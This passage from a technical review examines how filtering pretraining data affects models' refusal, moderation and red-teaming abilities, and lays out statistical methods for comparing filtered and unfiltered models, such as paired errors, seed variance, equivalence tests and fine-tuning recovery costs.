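Rathi and Radford suggest that token removal makes refusal easier because the model only has to separate words it has learned to predict from words it hasn't. Toxicity is different because abusive posts mostly use words that also appear in harmless text. Word familiarity may also explain the poor result for document filtering, since many medical words remained in the documents it kept and were only partly unfamiliar to the model.

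Tests of the models' internal signals support the explanation. A simple classifier could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as models grew. But the filtered models separated neurology from infectious disease poorly.

A moderator has to distinguish between posts on the same subject. On a forum about drug use, almost every post mentions drugs, so the moderator has to tell a warning about a contaminated batch from an offer to sell it. A model that only recognises the subject as unfamiliar would flag both posts or neither.

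The same weakness could affect refusal near a filter's boundary. The general requests in the test contained no medical questions, and the refusal experiment didn't include a separate set on biology, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would also refuse a student who asked how cells divide. A developer who filters dangerous biology would need to know that before relying on unfamiliarity to trigger refusals.

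### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish propensities from knowledge, which might reconcile these findings with their own success in filtering biology text. They define a propensity as a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as being abusive or trying to comply with a harmful request. Unlike a propensity, knowledge depends on precise information, and a model learns a particular scientific fact from a small share of its training documents. They suggest that exposure to bad examples may help a model resist bad propensities, whereas removing text works well against unwanted knowledge.

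Filtering the training data can't stop a model from learning to insult people, because fragments of almost any corpus are enough to teach it. Filtering is more effective against laboratory procedures, since a model can't improvise one that was absent from its training data.

To test this, the researchers compared two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on unfiltered text and one on text filtered for harmful content. The two scored about equally well on general benchmarks. The filtered model was only slightly better at resisting further training meant to make it comply with harmful requests, and it was much more vulnerable to one kind of prompt. This fits the hypothesis, although O'Brien and colleagues warn that results from such small models may not apply to large ones.

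Other evidence fits the hypothesis less well. In the C4 experiment, the strictest filter cut toxic continuations from 41.8% to 19.8%, so removing text can weaken a propensity. The hypothesis therefore has to be about whether the change lasts when someone tries to undo it. Refusal is also a propensity, and token removal made it easier to teach while document filtering made it harder, even though both removed medical knowledge. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar words explains that result better than the difference between knowledge and propensity.

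Recognising abuse also depends partly on knowing precise facts, such as what 88 means in a username or how delivery scams are usually worded. If filtering is good at removing precise facts, as the biology results suggest, it may be just as good at removing the ones a moderator needs. Many harmful acts also require both knowledge and willingness. Faking a convincing bank letter, for example, takes some knowledge of how banks write to customers and a willingness to deceive.

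The studies behind the hypothesis differ in model size and in what they measured, as well as in the kind of behaviour. The biology experiments mostly measured correct answers in models of 6.9 billion parameters, while the toxicity experiments measured abusive or compliant replies in models of 1 to 2 billion. A fairer test would train two models of the same size on the same corpus, with a body of facts filtered out for one and a style of behaviour filtered out for the other, and measure recognition, production and resistance to tampering in both.

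### Moderation and red-teaming in practice

The evidence that filtering weakens detection comes from small models and public collections of toxic statements. Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues both tested detection directly, but neither had a model apply a platform's written policy to a stream of real posts. Their tests also don't cover fraud, grooming or extremist recruitment, where a single message often looks harmless and the moderator has to follow the conversation.

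There is even less evidence on red-teaming. O'Brien and colleagues attacked filtered models to find their weaknesses, but neither they nor Maini and colleagues, Rathi and Radford, or the two toxicity studies tested whether filtered models could find weaknesses in other models. The nearest evidence is that with the strictest filter on C4, the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 84.6% to 55.0%. The model wrote less abuse when nobody requested it, but it might still have written realistic test cases if asked.

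Researchers could test whether filtering pretraining data makes a model worse at red-teaming by having a filtered and an unfiltered model write test requests for the same third system, then counting how many different faults each set exposes. Counting only the requests that look harmful would miss a lack of variety, because a filtered model might write a hundred versions of the same obvious request.

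A developer could release an assistant trained on filtered text and keep a model trained on unfiltered text for its own moderation and red-teaming. This would avoid the capability loss within the company, but would require a second pretraining run or a method such as gradient routing. It wouldn't help a small forum that builds its own moderation tool from the released model.

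## Comparing against a matched model trained on unfiltered data

A difference between a filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart is evidence about the filter only if the two models are otherwise identical and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Both conditions are hard to meet.

### Building the pair

A careful comparison takes five steps:

1. Choose one architecture, one set of training settings and one number of training tokens for both models.
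2. Run the filter and decide what will take the place of the text it removes.
3. Start both models from the same random parameters and show them the retained documents in the same order.
4. Give both models the same later training.
5. Test them on the same questions with the same prompts.

The comparison can mislead if only one model gets further training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, further training on non-viral measurements closed 63% of the filtered model's gap on viral mutations, measured against an unfiltered model without that training. When Maiwald and colleagues gave the unfiltered model the same training, it improved too, so the gap narrowed only from 0.116 to 0.091, about a fifth.

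Filling the space left by removed text causes more trouble, because every option changes something besides the filter.

| What replaces the removed text | What it keeps equal | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The retained text | The filtered model trains for fewer steps |
| Repeats of retained text | The number of tokens | The filtered model reads fewer distinct documents and sees some of them more often |
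| New text from the same sources | The number of tokens and their variety | The filtered model reads facts that the unfiltered model never saw |
| Approved text on nearby subjects | The number of tokens and roughly the share of science | The filtered model gets extra teaching in the subjects most at risk |

O'Brien and colleagues replaced the text their weak filter removed with both repeated data and approved science text. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model for 150,000 steps, so each sequence that remained after their widest filter appeared about 5% more often than it would have without filtering.

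A developer who plans to release a model trained with substitute science documents should test exactly that recipe. Measuring the effect of the removal itself requires a third model, trained on a corpus from which the same amount of text was removed at random and replaced in the same way. If the third model does as badly as the filtered one, the cause is repetition or a shortage of text, not the subject of the removed documents. Neither of these studies included such a model, nor did Tice and colleagues.

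Removing a document also shifts the documents after it, so the two models train on the retained text in different batches. A developer can prevent this by putting each substitute in the removed document's exact position. Loss masking avoids the problem because it leaves the text in place.

### Using the same questions for both models

Suppose a developer gives both models 400 questions on a harmless subject, with these results:

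| | Unfiltered model right | Unfiltered model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model right | 170 | 20 |
| Filtered model wrong | 40 | 170 |

The unfiltered model scores 52.5% and the filtered model 47.5%, a difference of −5 points. If the developer treats the scores as coming from two unrelated samples of questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the difference has a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference then runs from about −12 to +2 points, so the developer reports no significant drop.

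That calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. The models agree on 340 of them, and much of the uncertainty in each score comes from how hard those questions happen to be, which affects both models alike. A paired calculation uses the difference on each question, which is −1 for the 40 lost answers, +1 for the 20 gained and 0 for the rest. Its standard error is

√((60 ÷ 400 − 0.05²) ÷ 400) = 0.019, or 1.9 points

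The interval now runs from about −9 to −1, which excludes zero. McNemar's exact test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama, gives the same result more directly. It uses only the 60 questions on which the models differ, which split 40 to 20. Sixty tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 1.3% of the time.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula. If the two scores have standard errors *A* and *B*, and the models' results on individual questions have a correlation *r*, then

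paired standard error = √(*A*² + *B*² − 2*rAB*)

In the example, *r* is about 0.7. Pairing helps less when the models agree less. If they had differed on 200 questions, split 110 to 90, the drop would still be 5 points, but the paired error would be 3.5 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions, and pairing cut the error only from about 1.6 points to 1.3. A matched pair should agree more often than models from different developers, unless both are so weak that they guess most of the answers.

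Questions in filtering studies often come in groups, which increases the uncertainty again. If the developer wrote the 400 questions from 100 research papers, four to a paper, a model that never learned a paper's subject may miss all four. If the differences between the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the standard error would rise from 1.9 to 3.0 and the 5-point drop would no longer be significant. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for groups tripled the standard error of real models' scores.

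Researchers also usually compare several filters at once. Of the 15 pairs in Mandujano Reyes's comparison, five differed significantly before correction for the number of comparisons and three afterwards. A developer testing four filters against one unfiltered model could divide the usual 5% significance threshold by four, which is the simplest correction. The 40-to-20 split, with a p-value of 1.3%, would then just miss the 1.25% threshold.

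### Training the same model twice

A paired error of 1.9 points accounts only for variation from the choice of questions. It supports the claim that this filtered model is worse than this unfiltered one. Showing that the filter made it worse also requires knowing how much two models differ when only the random seed changes, since the seed sets the initial parameters and the order of the data.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares repeating a training run to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. In its fine-tuning experiments, the test had a sampling error of ±3.4 points, and variation between training runs was about twice as large. Pretraining may differ, but a gap between one filtered model and one unfiltered model could also come from variation between runs rather than from the filtering.

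Averages over many tests are steadier than scores on a single test. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. A short first stage of training on artificial sequences raised those averages by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the same treatment's effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a researcher with only one pair of models could have reported either a loss or a gain.

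The gains in the average were steadier than the scores themselves, which suggests that sharing a seed cancels some of the noise. But if the paired runs had been unrelated, three gains this close together would still occur about one time in ten. Matching seeds also may not help much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training a 300-million-parameter model five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 nats with different initial parameters, 0.0072 with different data orders and 0.0082 with both. Fixing one source of randomness therefore left almost all of the variation. A filter changes the text, so some variation would probably remain even with both sources fixed.

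The random choice of replacement text also adds noise. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) repeated the random selection of training text several times for models of 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters. Scores on a set of targeted tests had a standard deviation of up to 0.56 points across selections, about the same as across training seeds.

Suppose that retraining shifts a model's true accuracy in the harmless subject with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two models then has a standard deviation of 2.1 points from training alone. Combining this with the 1.9 points from the choice of questions gives a total of 2.9 points, which makes the 5-point drop inconclusive again. Training three pairs of models would reduce the training part to 1.2 points, while adding more questions would not reduce it.

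Repeated training runs can show whether a score difference between two corpora is larger than the variation between runs, which one run per corpus cannot. In *ReScraper* (2026), researchers trained a 400-million-parameter model five times on each of two cleaned corpora. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations near 0.004, and the worst run on the better corpus scored higher than the best run on the other. They repeated runs only at their smallest model size because of the cost.

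A developer can find out which tests are too noisy with less compute by comparing scores across the last few saved checkpoints of a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models of a billion parameters, varying either the initial parameters or the data order. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these models also varied more between the final checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). On the challenge set of ARC, a model's score stayed within a range of 1.7 points over its final 30 checkpoints. Averaging scores over the checkpoints also makes them steadier. This doesn't replace a second run, because all the checkpoints share one training history.

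*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied widely across eight runs of 1.3-billion-parameter models, even with the data order fixed, but that HellaSwag results and Wikipedia perplexity were relatively stable. Those two measures are useful for detecting small general changes, but neither targets the subjects a safety filter puts at risk.

Maiwald and colleagues trained one model for each combination of size and filter. As they acknowledge, their p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁹, account for variation between proteins but not between training runs. The consistency of their main result is stronger evidence for it. The damage to viral proteins grew at each of five model sizes and, in the 650-million-parameter model, at every checkpoint they tested. Chance differences between runs would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

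### Testing for equivalence

Now suppose the filtered model had lost 32 answers and gained 28. The drop would be 1 point, with a standard error of 1.9, which is far from significant. But the 90% interval would run from −4.2 to +2.2, so a loss of 4 points would still be plausible. The test would support reporting "no significant drop" but not "no drop".

An equivalence test assumes that the two models differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. The developer first sets a margin, the largest difference it would consider negligible. The standard procedure then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject a loss at least as large as the margin and one to reject a gain at least as large. At the usual 5% level, a model passes both if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin on either side of zero. With a margin of 2 points, the model in the example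 fails. A developer concerned only with capability loss can skip the test for gains.

If the two models disagree on 15% of the questions and filtering has no real effect on accuracy, the developer needs about 3,200 questions for an 80% chance of showing that any loss or gain is under 2 percentage points. This figure doesn't account for variation between training runs.

Maiwald and colleagues ran such a test, which is unusual. They found that filtering changed loss on non-viral proteins by less than 0.02 nats, which is much stronger evidence than a non-significant difference would have been. However, they don't explain why they chose 0.02, even though this threshold determines how large an effect the test can rule out.

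A rise of 0.02 nats means that the model typically gives the correct amino acid about 2% less probability. This margin is small, but it is larger than some of the damage the filter was meant to do. The tier 1 filter, which removes all viruses, raised loss on *viral* proteins by only 0.006 nats in the smallest model and 0.019 in the next, both within the margin. In the 650-million-parameter model, it raised loss on proteins from bacteria-infecting and unclassified viruses by 0.029 nats, not much more than the margin.

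The margin can also be compared with the gain from longer training. The original ESM-2 model of that size trained for 500,000 steps and has a non-viral loss 0.042 nats lower than the version trained for 150,000. An increase of 0.02 nats would therefore cancel about half the benefit of more than tripling the training. The comparison is rough, because the original model may have trained on some of the test proteins.

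A defensible margin should be based on what the model will be used for. Vets could say how many extra wrong answers on poisoning would stop them from using it, and the developer could set the margin below that number before seeing any results. Each important subject needs its own margin, since an average can hide a loss in one of them. The margin also has to be large compared with the noise between training runs. If protein models vary as much as the small language models in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 0.02 nats about one time in twelve. Maiwald and colleagues' result is more secure than that suggests, since the difference stayed below 0.008 at all five sizes.

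### Converting a loss into compute

A loss increase of 0.1 nats in immunology is hard to compare with one in law, because the two kinds of text differ in predictability and in how fast models improve on them. One solution is to calculate how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's loss. Rathi and Radford do this by training unfiltered models of several sizes and plotting their loss in a domain against compute on logarithmic axes. They then interpolate linearly between neighbouring models on the plot to find the compute at which the unfiltered loss equals the filtered model's.

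For instance, suppose that unfiltered models reach a loss of 2.8 on immunology papers with 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and 2.6 with 10²⁰, while a filtered model trained with 10²⁰ reaches 2.7. On log-log axes, a line between the two unfiltered models passes through 2.7 at about 3.1 × 10¹⁹ operations. An unfiltered model would therefore need 69% less compute to match the filtered model in immunology, which means that filtering increased the compute needed to reach that loss by a factor of about 3.2.

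This gives developers a unit they already budget in. It also turns small differences in loss, including those due to chance, into large differences in compute. At the rate of improvement in the example, the run-to-run variation measured in *Pre-training under infinite compute* would shift the estimate by about 14%, so an apparent slowdown of 10% from one pair of models is weak evidence of a real one.

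The conversion also assumes that equal loss means equal ability. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite evidence that this holds as long as the models have the same pretraining data, which filtered and unfiltered models do not. The filtered model in the example might reason about immunology much better than a smaller unfiltered model with the same loss, but lack the names of half the immune cells, which the smaller model knows. This is one reason Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models on questions. Another is that loss masking acts directly on the quantity that loss measures.

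### What recovery by fine-tuning shows

Researchers often report how much further training it takes to restore an ability that a model lost through filtering. This measures how well the safeguard resists an attacker, but not how serious the loss is, which can be substantial even if anyone can restore the ability for under $80.

In the protein results, the cost of recovery seems to depend more on how quickly a model learns a family of proteins than on how much filtering hurt its performance on them. The filters had raised loss most on human-infecting viruses outside the biosecurity lists, yet the 650-million-parameter models recovered on those by the first checkpoint, for $2 or less. Recovery on bacteria-infecting and unclassified viruses cost about $14 to $15, although the damage there was much smaller.

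If restoring the removed text restores a lost ability, the missing text is a better explanation for the loss than shuffled order or repetition. This isn't proof, because concentrated training on a subject can raise an ability above the level reached with unfiltered data. After training on viral proteins, the 650-million-parameter model predicted viral contacts 1.87 points better than the model trained on unfiltered data.

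An average can also recover before all of its parts do. After 5,000 steps, most viral mutation assays were close to the unfiltered model's results, but the worst was still 0.136 below. Users also have to notice a gap before they can repair it, and the price Maiwald and colleagues give leaves out finding the data. That is reasonable for public protein sequences, but language data can cost far more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues, who used WMDP's biology papers in their attacks, note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

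### Price and cheaper substitutes

Training one of Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models took 20,000 H100 hours, which would cost $80,000 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. A pair would cost $160,000. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,600 hours (five days on 128 chips) for a run of the same size, and did all their pretraining under a $476,000 contract. Repeating a pair five times would have exceeded that budget, which explains why single runs are normal in this field.

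Testing existing models costs far less than training new ones. Most of the models O'Brien and colleagues released come with intermediate checkpoints, and anyone with a good set of immunology or toxicology questions can run the comparison. O'Brien and colleagues didn't release the documents they removed, but they published their filtering code and started from a public corpus, so a tester may be able to work out which documents are missing. Tice and colleagues released a similar family of models that differ in the text about AI they were trained on. They built their unfiltered model on O'Brien and colleagues' pretrained checkpoint. Reusing a baseline this way roughly halves the cost of a matched pair, provided that the new run copies the old settings exactly. The two suites cover only a few filters at one model size, and with a single model for each condition, a tester can't measure the noise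 between runs.

Late branching also saves compute. The developer trains one model most of the way, then continues it twice, once with the intervention and once without. The midtraining versions that Tice and colleagues compared share everything up to the last 9% of training, so each branch takes roughly a tenth of the compute of a full run. Branches also seem to vary less than separate full runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter run on three separate sets of text. The average of ten tests varied by only 0.1 points, although ARC-Easy alone ranged from 73.8 to 75.1.

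Late branching suits interventions that a developer would make late, such as alignment midtraining or a filter on midtraining data. It is a poor test of a filter on pretraining data, because both branches have already learned from the text that the filter would have removed. Both may retain a rare fact from the first 90% of training, in which case the comparison would show no loss. The low variation between branches also doesn't indicate how much models trained separately from the start would vary.

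### Small models as a guide to large ones

Researchers can do many more training runs with small models, but the results may not carry over to larger ones. Heineman and colleagues tested this with models trained on 25 corpora. For each pair of corpora, they checked whether small models, with 60 to 750 million parameters, ranked the two in the same order as billion-parameter models did. Agreement was higher on benchmarks where the differences between models were large compared with the noise between checkpoints (correlation of 0.79). It also improved when they used a perplexity-based measure instead of counting correct answers.

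A filtered corpus and its unfiltered original usually share more than 90% of their text, so the difference between them will often be smaller than the differences in that experiment, and small models will rank them less reliably. Predicting the size of a loss is also harder than ranking the corpora correctly. In the protein experiments, the loss in performance on viral proteins was about 29 times as large at 3 billion parameters as at 8 million. It was also still growing when training stopped, at less than a third of the length that ESM-2's developers used, so short runs can understate a loss, as small models can.

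Small models are also sensitive to their training settings. Lourie and colleagues found that only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss for a model of 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With 16 settings tried at each size, they couldn't see the regular relation between size and loss, and needed 256 to estimate it accurately. If a researcher tunes the settings on unfiltered text and reuses them on filtered text, part of an apparent drop in capability could come from settings that don't suit the filtered text. Lourie and colleagues expect research on training data to need different methods from theirs, which hold the data fixed.

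A developer with a limited compute budget could divide it between several model sizes. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, training ten pairs of billion-parameter models on 80 billion tokens each would use less than half the compute of one of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs. These pairs would measure the small-scale loss and its noise well, and one or two larger pairs could show whether the loss grows with size.
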